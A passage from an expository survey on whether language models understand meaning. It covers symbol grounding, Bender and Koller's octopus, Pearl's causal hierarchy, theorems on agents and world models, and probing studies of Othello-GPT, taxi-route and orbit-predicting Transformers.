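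The argument may not apply to language models. Harnad defined a symbol system as one that manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, and he denied that neural networks were symbol systems. But the networks in his proposal receive input from the senses, while a language model receives tokens, and the number that stands for a token is as arbitrary as the shape of a Chinese character. His dictionary example therefore fits language models, even if his definition of a symbol system doesn't. In *Language Writ Large*, an exchange with ChatGPT that he published in 2024, Harnad wrote that his own answer to whether such models understand would be "no, but", and then asked how they perform so remarkably without understanding.

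### What relations between words can carry

One reply to Harnad is that not every word needs a link to a thing. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes how Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this position. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and "justice" has no clear object either. According to Piantadosi and Hill, the meaning of such expressions comes from their place in a web of related concepts. People use those concepts when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence about how the concepts are related.

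There is evidence that language models pick up such relations even for words that describe things we perceive. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point, so some words lie closer together than others. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues of color words in models trained only on text. The arrangement of the words matched the arrangement of colors in human perception.

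A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick shows more clearly how a model can use such a structure. They gave GPT-3 a small grid world in text form, with a few examples of direction words used in it. The model could then use direction words the examples had not covered. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole world, so that "north" pointed somewhere new, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random.

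These results make sense if text gives the model something like a map without a compass. North is opposite south and a quarter turn from east however the map is turned, so these relations alone can't determine which way north is. A few examples can, and the model can then work out the other direction words from their relations to those. If words are assigned to directions at random, no rotation of the map fits. Harnad may be right that symbols alone never supply the last link to the world, but the experiment suggests that a model trained on text can need very few examples to make that link. An important limit is that the grid was itself text, so Patel and Pavlick connected direction words to positions on a page rather than to directions in physical space.

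The idea that meaning lies in relations between concepts also faces philosophical objections. Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block's version of the theory required the web of concepts to connect sensory input with behavior, and a text-trained model has neither in any straightforward sense. They also doubt whether statistical correlations are the right kind of relations. Someone who understands "bachelor" is committed to bachelors being unmarried, whereas a model may give "unmarried" a high probability after "bachelor" without being committed to anything. Another objection is that if every concept gets its meaning from all the others, changing one could change them all.

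Text is probably also a poor source for things people seldom write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models without grounding struggle to represent the sensory and motor features of words. Casto and colleagues stress that researchers still disagree about which kinds of meaning the statistics of language can capture.

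### The octopus on the cable

The argument of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, is aimed directly at language models. It depends on two definitions. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning as the relation between a piece of language and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to convey by it. The reasoning then has three steps:

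1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. A learner can't work out a relation from one side of it alone, so a language model has no way to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story, which van Duijn and colleagues retell. Two castaways, each alone on an island, send each other written messages through a cable on the seabed. A very clever octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually begins to answer in place of one of the castaways. It handles small talk well. But when the other castaway asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus can't give a useful reply, because it has never had access to bears or anything else the messages are about.

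Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect a system's lack of meaning to show in what it does. This is hard to check with bears today because, while the octopus saw only two people's messages, a language model's training text contains plenty of advice about bears. A sensible answer from a chatbot might only repeat what somebody else worked out. A better test would be to ask about a situation that nobody has described.

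The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the experiments on color and direction are evidence against a strong version of that step. Text written by people who live in the world reflects how the world is arranged, so a learner can discover something about the other side of the relation, though it may still not discover what a particular speaker intends. Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the grid-world study, argues that thought experiments can't settle the question, and that researchers should examine whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

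Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen object to the argument on different grounds. They draw on the theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, in which a name refers to something because a chain of uses links it back to the original naming. The speaker needs no direct contact with the thing and very little knowledge of it. Someone who believes that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano was a painter is wrong about Peano, which is possible only if the name still refers to him. If a language model counts as part of the community that uses the name, its "Peano" may refer to him too. By the same reasoning, the word "bear" refers to bears when the octopus passes it on.

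Millière and Buckner identify a gap in this reply. Kripke required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design can replace this intention, because the model reproduces the way people have used the name. Others drop the requirement, since people sometimes refer to things involuntarily. Neither answer deals easily with new names. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and invent a name for one part of it, and there are then no earlier speakers from whom it could inherit the reference.

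Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that the model's words refer to things. The word "bear" on a warning sign also refers to bears, but the sign doesn't understand anything. The philosopher Emma Borg accepts that language models' words inherit meaning, but holds that the models still lack what conscious understanding requires. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore have an answer to the charge that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, but their answer doesn't show that a chatbot would know how to help the islander facing the bear.

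In Bender and Koller's view, the training data would have to change. Pairing text with something outside language might help, even with the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, but adding more text would not. This is a much smaller change than Searle requires, and some developers would hardly call it a breakthrough.

### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

Part of the human brain may be in a similar position to a text-trained model. Casto and colleagues describe a network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that is active when people listen to speech, read or talk, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. It reacts as strongly to the grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. Severe damage to this network can leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. Casto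 and colleagues conclude that it builds only a shallow representation of a sentence, based on patterns in how people use words.

They propose that deep understanding requires the language system to pass information on to other parts of the brain, a step they call exportation. One of their examples is the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader may picture the man scraping the glue off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together. The sentence describes neither, so the reader must draw on knowledge of objects and movements to fill in the scene.

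The best evidence for exportation concerns thoughts about other people's minds. A region at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds when people read about what a character believes, even if nobody asks them about it. It also responds to silent films in which viewers have to work out what someone is thinking, so it isn't specific to language. The evidence for objects, places and movements is weaker. Several studies found that words such as "kick" activate areas involved in moving the leg, but researchers disagree about when this happens and whether understanding the word depends on it. Some related findings have failed to replicate. Casto and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed behavioral measure of how deeply someone has understood a sentence, which makes the hypothesis difficult to disprove.

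Casto and colleagues consider early language models such as GPT-2 the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. They leave open whether deep understanding requires additional modules equivalent to the brain's other systems, such as a physics simulator, a program for formal logic or a component that models other minds. Developers can attach such modules, much as they already let a language model send a calculation to a separate program. But Casto and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained only on text developed separate specializations for language and for other kinds of thinking within a single network. If additional modules aren't needed, ordinary training could produce the shift from shallow to deep understanding.

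### Do images change the argument?

Many current models learn from images as well as text. For Searle this makes no difference, because the program receives an image as numbers and processes them according to rules, just as he would process the symbols from the robot's camera.

Training on pictures as well as text matters much more to Harnad's argument. A network that learns to match names with pictures is close to the mechanism he proposed in 1990. If it can recognize horses and stripes, it has what it needs to recognize a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". But pictures don't let the network handle objects, and Harnad thought grounding in movement would be as important as grounding in the senses.

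A model trained on images falls outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model, so their proof doesn't apply to it. But the model may still not learn meaning in their sense, because a photograph of a bear can show what the word "bear" refers to without showing what someone wants when they shout it.

Millière and Buckner go further and describe a view on which images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. On this view, developed by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state represents the world if training selected it for carrying information about the world. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't obviously do that, but training it on human preferences might, because people tend to prefer factually accurate answers. A text-only model could then represent facts about lemons, while a model trained on photographs of lemons could fail to.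 The argument is weaker where people can't check an answer, because they may reward one that merely sounds accurate.

Adding images has helped less than one might expect. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models that process both images and text did poorly on relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study that found many of the known problems persist. Captions may be part of the reason. Cups are rarely under tables, so a model can match "a cup on a table" to the right photograph by detecting a cup and a table, without learning what "on" means.

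Acting gives a model a different kind of contact with the things words refer to. A system that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of "delete" and "file", which the octopus never had. But this feedback mostly arrives as text in the model's input, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers train it further on records of such episodes. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that tests whether acting this way changes how a model represents the words.

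## Can a system learn from observation what its actions would do?

A system can learn what deleting a file does by deleting one, but a model in pretraining takes no actions. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. If language models can't learn cause and effect from passive data, training them on more text won't fix that.

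### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How does seeing X change the probability of Y? | What does a symptom indicate about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | What happens to Y if I do X? | Will aspirin cure my headache? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | What would Y have been if I had acted differently? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

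*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates association with customers who buy toothpaste and are therefore more likely to buy floss as well. A shop can learn this from its sales records. The records don't show whether customers would buy more floss if the shop put free toothpaste in every basket. In Pearl's notation, P(floss | toothpaste) is the probability that customers who chose toothpaste buy floss, and P(floss | do(toothpaste)) is the probability that customers buy floss when someone else puts toothpaste in their baskets.

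*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which each level leads to a different verdict on a drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

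The drug does harm on average, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if no one did. The hospital's records still make it look excellent, because 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones. The counterfactual level shows that the doctors nevertheless chose well whom to treat. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of the untreated patients who survived, 89% would have died with it. Under the doctors' choices, 44% of all patients survive, which is better than treating everyone or no one.

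Anyone who knows the answers at a higher level can work out those below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observation as an intervention that changes nothing. Working out higher-level answers from lower-level ones is harder.

### A switch, a lamp and a hidden timer

In world A, a switch controls a lamp and is on at random half the time. In world B, a hidden timer is on half the time and controls both the switch and the lamp, which are not connected to each other.

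| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and lamp both on | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Switch and lamp both off | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| One on, the other off | Never | Never |
| Lamp on after someone forces the switch on | Always | 50% of the time |

Forcing the switch on in world B doesn't change the timer, so the lamp is on only if the timer is on. In Pearl's notation, P(lamp on | switch on) is 1 in both worlds, while P(lamp on | do(switch on)) is 1 in A and 0.5 in B.

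A network trained to predict the next row of a log of switch and lamp states would have the same loss in either world, however long the log. Experiments can quickly distinguish the two worlds. If someone forces the switch on and the lamp stays dark, they can't be in world A. If the lamp lights in all of ten separate trials, that result is 1,024 times as probable in A as in B.

### A pill and a coin

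Experiments also have a limit. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a pill and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and let U be a fair coin toss, independent of X, that stands for everything else about the patient. In world C, Y = U, so the pill does nothing. In world D, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The pill cures patients whose U is 0 and prevents recovery in those whose U is 1.

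A randomized trial gives the same result in both worlds, because half the patients recover with the pill and half recover without it. Now take a patient who swallowed the pill and did not recover, so that X = 1 and Y = 0. Would she have recovered without it? Counterfactuals of this kind take three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction:

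1. Work out U from what happened. In world C it must be 0, and in world D it must be 1.
2. Change X to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute Y. In world C it is still 0, so she would have stayed ill. In world D it is 0 xor 1 = 1, so the pill made the difference.

Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same equations for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one of their models and would certainly have lived in the other. No trial of the treatment can distinguish the two models while U, part of the hidden background, is unmeasured. If researchers found a way to measure U, perhaps as a gene, they could run the trial separately for each value of U and see the difference, but U would then no longer be hidden.

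### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that these examples are typical. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which consist of one equation for each variable, a set of background factors that enter the equations, and the probabilities of those factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. For almost every such model, there are others that match it on everything at one level but differ from it at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

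When variables depend on one another, observation alone never determines what an intervention would do, because a mathematician can always construct a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets all of them, like the timer in world B. Knowing the effects of interventions usually doesn't determine counterfactuals either, but there are a few exceptions. In world A, for example, once experiments show that the lamp always follows the switch, it is certain that the lamp would have been off had the switch been off.

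The theorem means that a learner needs some assumption in addition to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general ban on learning causes from observation. Suppose researchers know that the doctors in the drug example decide whom to treat by blood pressure and otherwise at random. In the hospital's records, every treated patient with high blood pressure survives, and so do 1.6% of the treated patients without it. Since 23.75% of all patients have high blood pressure, the researchers can calculate that treating everyone would save 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25 of them. They get the right answer without running the trial, but they can't confirm the assumption about the doctors from the records alone.

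### Does it follow that language models can't learn causes?

People sometimes turn the theorem into an argument against language models:

1. A language model learns only from observation.
2. Observation alone doesn't settle what an intervention would do.
3. A language model therefore can't learn what causes what.

The first premise is true of the documents, since the model doesn't choose what people write, but it is misleading about the things the documents describe. Medical journals report randomized trials, repair manuals describe what happens when someone replaces a part, and people write online about what they did to their computers. If the training text for world B included the sentence "I forced the switch on and the lamp stayed dark", it would contain the fact that separates B from A. Text about a system can therefore carry information from the second level, and sometimes from the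 third, when a writer explains why something happened.

A critic can reply that the model then only repeats other people's causal knowledge. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites Willig and colleagues, who hold that language models recite the causal facts in their data and so won't generalize beyond them. That might be true of a given model, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't support it. The theorem limits what data can settle and doesn't distinguish a learner that memorizes reports of experiments from one that combines them to predict the result of a new experiment. High scores don't settle the question either, since language models had reached leading accuracy on tests of causal reasoning by 2023 and researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning or recalling.

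Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of others' experiments. Their artificial world had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program first intervened on each variable in turn, then used what it had found to make one named variable as large as possible. A network was trained to imitate recordings of the expert, and never acted during training. D never influenced E in those recordings, even indirectly.

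In the test, the network did its own experiments, in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. Its reward was close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's much more closely than those of four simpler rules. Two of these rules relied on correlations, and two on crude summaries of the experiments, such as repeating whichever action had gone with the highest value. In a harder version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations missing from the recordings.

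This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because training gave the network a method, and the facts about D and E came from interventions it made during the test. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only observe during the test, the method was not enough.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. These experiments used small, tidy environments, and the network had a near-perfect expert to copy. An earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues found that plain imitation worked poorly on a different causal task. The results are therefore good evidence that passive training can teach a strategy for finding causes, but we can't infer much from them about how often training on ordinary text does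 so.

The first premise is weaker still for today's agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A programming agent that changes one line, runs the tests and reads the error message has intervened and seen the result. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the second level for this reason, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) does the same for multi-armed bandits, a simple form of trial and error in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options. What an agent can learn this way depends on what it can change, so an agent that only edits programs can learn what causes a crash but not whether the pill works.

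### What a robust agent must have learned

We can also ask what a system that already acts well must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

They consider an agent that sees some variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Three main conditions apply:

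1. The decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect the score. A bet on the lamp fits, since it doesn't change the lamp.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is best everywhere.
3. The agent does well after every local intervention on any of the relevant variables, and after random mixtures of these interventions. Someone tells the agent which change has occurred, but it can't practice in the changed environment.

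"Does well" means the agent has low regret, the gap between its average score and the best possible average score. If the regret is zero, then in almost all such environments Richens and Everitt can recover the full causal diagram and all the probabilities for everything that influences the score. They do this by varying the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent changes its decision.

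Suppose the agent bets on the lamp and wins one point for correctly saying whether it is on. With probability m, someone forces the lamp off. Otherwise, they force the switch on, and the lamp lights with an unknown probability q. The lamp is therefore on with probability (1 - m) × q, and a perfect agent says "on" while this exceeds 0.5. If it changes to "off" when m reaches 0.375, then 0.625 × q = 0.5, so q must be 0.8. In world A the agent would change at m = 0.5, and in world B as soon as m rose above zero. An observer can tell which world the agent is in from its bets, without asking it about causes.

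An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.02 points, it might change its bet anywhere between m = 0.3625 and m = 0.3875, which would put q between 0.784 and 0.816. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may then be impossible to recover. They also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

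The theorem's third condition already requires success under interventions, so the theorem doesn't offer a way around the hierarchy theorem. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee an agent that meets this condition. With only the log of switch and lamp positions and no further assumptions, a system can't determine whether to change its bet at m = 0.5 or immediately.

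### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

Betting on a lamp is a single decision that doesn't affect the lamp. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their surroundings over many steps. It responds to an old dispute in AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behavior could emerge from acting and perceiving without any internal representation.

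The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the current one. Every state can be reached from every other, there are at least two actions, and the chances of moving between states don't change over time. The agent receives a goal made of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in a sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives; for example, a maintenance robot might succeed by either repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 - δ) times the best possible. If δ = 0.1, it must be at least 90% of the best possible.

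A world model here means a table of probabilities that gives, for each state and action, the chance of ending up in each next state. Richens and colleagues extract one by setting the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a robot has a 0.7 probability of lifting a wet glass without dropping it, and we want to find this number from its choices alone. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the robot a goal that involves ten attempts, with a return to the same starting state after each.
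2. Let it succeed in either of two ways: at most r of the lifts work, or more than r do. The robot's first action commits it to one of them.
3. Raise r from 0 to 10 and record where the robot's choice changes.

A perfect robot bets on "more" at r = 6, because the probability of more than six good lifts is 0.65, and switches to "at most" at r = 7, because the probability of at most seven is 0.62. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. If δ were 0.4, the robot would also be allowed to bet on "more" at r = 7, and the estimate might come out as 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome fills in the table.

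The theorem bounds the error for a transition of probability p by the square root of 2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)). For p = 0.7, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must therefore encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long goals. It may still be badly wrong about rare events, because an error of 0.02 is small for the wet glass but huge for an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

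They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly with the inverse square root of the goal depth, as in the bound. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, although the environment was very small.

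### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal achieves at least half of the best possible result, yet its choices carry no information about its surroundings. Below that threshold, randomness makes the estimate less accurate but still possible. For the wet glass with 100 attempts, the largest error is about 0.07 if δ is 0.1 and about 0.13 if δ is 0.45.

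Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as "r good lifts in a row, or s failures in a row". A perfect robot chooses three good lifts over one failure, since 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is more than 0.3, but it chooses one failure over four good lifts, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 is less. Those two choices show that the probability of a good lift is between 0.68 and 0.72. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the 2025 theorem.

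The extension to partial observation covers even a robot for which every state looks the same, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, which the robot can reach without noticing, and that it has unlimited time. It can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only decision is the first one, about which outcome is more likely. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a perfect robot in that world would not need to know anything about the hidden states. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result.

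This makes the theorems weaker accounts of intelligence. An agent could meet the proof's conditions by knowing the right probabilities and comparing them correctly, even if it had no skill at finding its way around.

### From a model in the choices to understanding

When Richens and colleagues write that an agent contains a world model, they mean that someone could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. A gigantic table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the same test, much as Block's machine would pass a conversation test. The table would be as impractical as Block's machine, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Finding out whether a trained network has something more compact, and uses it, would require examining the network's internal activity.

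The 2025 theorem also requires less causal knowledge of an agent than the paper's title might suggest. Suppose an agent in the lamp worlds can only wait or restart the system. It could learn perfectly how often the switch and lamp come on together, reach every goal as often as possible, and still not know whether the switch controls the lamp. The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem would have to know, because it must cope when someone forces the switch on or off. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

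Neither theorem covers the third level. An agent could bet perfectly on every possible trial of the pill, giving a probability of 0.5 each time, and still be unable to determine whether the patient who stayed ill would have recovered without the pill.

Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent can't robustly control a system without "understanding" it, by which they mean having a causal model of it. That fits Woodward's criterion, since such an agent's choices contain the answers to a wide range of what-if questions. The conclusion doesn't cover understanding that depends on experience or on a particular history. It also applies only to agents that meet the theorem's conditions, and the proofs don't show that any language model does. A critic of today's systems can accept the proofs and still argue that these systems aren't robust enough for the theorem to apply. The dispute is then about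 how well the systems perform when someone changes their surroundings in ways that their training didn't cover.

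## What do models trained to predict represent inside?

Researchers have to examine a trained network's internal activity to find out whether it contains a compact model of its subject or something closer to a huge table. Most of this research uses small networks trained on one subject, such as a board game, a street plan or the orbits of planets, where researchers know exactly what a correct internal model would contain.

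### Reading a board out of a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each square was just a token, so the input didn't indicate which squares were neighbors.

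After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When tested on those missing games, this copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

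Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network with probes. A probe is a simple model trained to read a given quantity out of a network's internal activity. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on part of a game and record the activity at one of its layers, which here is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Work out the true board from the moves.
3. Train the probe to tell from the 512 numbers whether a given square is empty, black or white.
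4. Test the probe on positions that it didn't see in training.

A linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares. A probe with one extra layer of processing was wrong about only 1.7%. When Li and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the error never fell below 25%, so the probe's accuracy on the trained model depended on something the model had learned.

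The result also depends on how researchers label the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours", which swap every turn, instead of "black" and "white". The first linear probes therefore failed partly because they used the wrong labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

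### From reading to editing

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains enough information to work out the board, but not that the network uses that information. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could do the calculation itself from any complete record of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely, but the board might still be present in the activity without affecting the network's predictions.

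Li and colleagues tested this by editing the representation. They paused Othello-GPT partway through its calculation, changed its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the calculation continue. If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves in its input hasn't changed.

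The network's predictions matched the edited board almost perfectly. In 1,000 test cases, the predicted set of moves differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. The network had never processed a game that led to such a board, yet the average error was only 0.06. These edits are causal interventions inside the network, and their results are strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from something that works like a board.

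### Good routes from an impossible map

A high rate of legal moves is much weaker evidence, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that ignores the grid and names a column at random makes an illegal move only when that column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

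They proposed comparing longer continuations instead. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A model that accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other is treating the same place as if it were two different places.

To apply this test, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated lists of turns between them, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one Transformer on the shortest routes, one on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

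The researchers then tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours on the shortest-route model by replacing 10% of its turns with the legal turn that it ranked lowest. Its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. In 2025, Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the model had no real "conception of Manhattan".

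The same test found a difference between two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked alike when probed. The version trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. It also broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it.

### A second look at the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, they could also read which intersection a given turn would lead to.

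Their editing experiment resembles the one on Othello-GPT. For example, when the taxi is one turn west of its destination, the right move is east. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection just south of the destination and checked whether the model now chose north. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the move that suited the edited position 93% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection. They also found a separate representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations.

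Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's strange routes, which it produced despite having a good map, to the way it stores intersections. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the model's activity, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the representation of another intersection can become the strongest, and the model then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their goal. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map began 32 moves away.

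The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the failures. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, which eliminated only about a quarter. The score for treating two routes to the same place alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Losing its place therefore accounts for much of the model's trouble, but perhaps not all of it. The explanation also suggests why the earlier control was misleading. Random errors are spread evenly over the routes, but a model that confuses particular intersections under particular conditions makes errors that follow a pattern.

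The other two taxi models really do seem to lack a good map:

| Training routes | Routes to the same place treated alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% hostile detours | Intersections read reliably | Streets read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The first two columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. The most likely cause of the difference between the models is the variety of the routes they were trained on. All three learned by predicting the next turn, and the model trained on nearly shortest routes is as large as the random-walk model, so neither the objective nor size explains the difference. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict them without representing the streets they avoid.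 This also fits the theorems about agents, which imply an internal model only when an agent succeeds under a wide range of goals or changes.

How much a model appears to represent also depends on the probing method, so a single figure can leave out a lot. Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe that named the current intersection correctly in 91% of cases for the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues later used a stricter method, which compares the model's activity with the average activity recorded at each intersection, and counted how many intersections that method identified reliably.

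### Kepler's predictions without Newton's law

Board games and street plans have a finite number of positions. Physics is a harder test because a compact law covers endless cases. Kepler's rules predict a planet's future position, but Newton's law of gravity also applies to problems they don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a Transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

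A model with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens representing the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The researchers then tuned the model to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they tuned it on forces from a much larger set of 10,000 simulated solar systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's:

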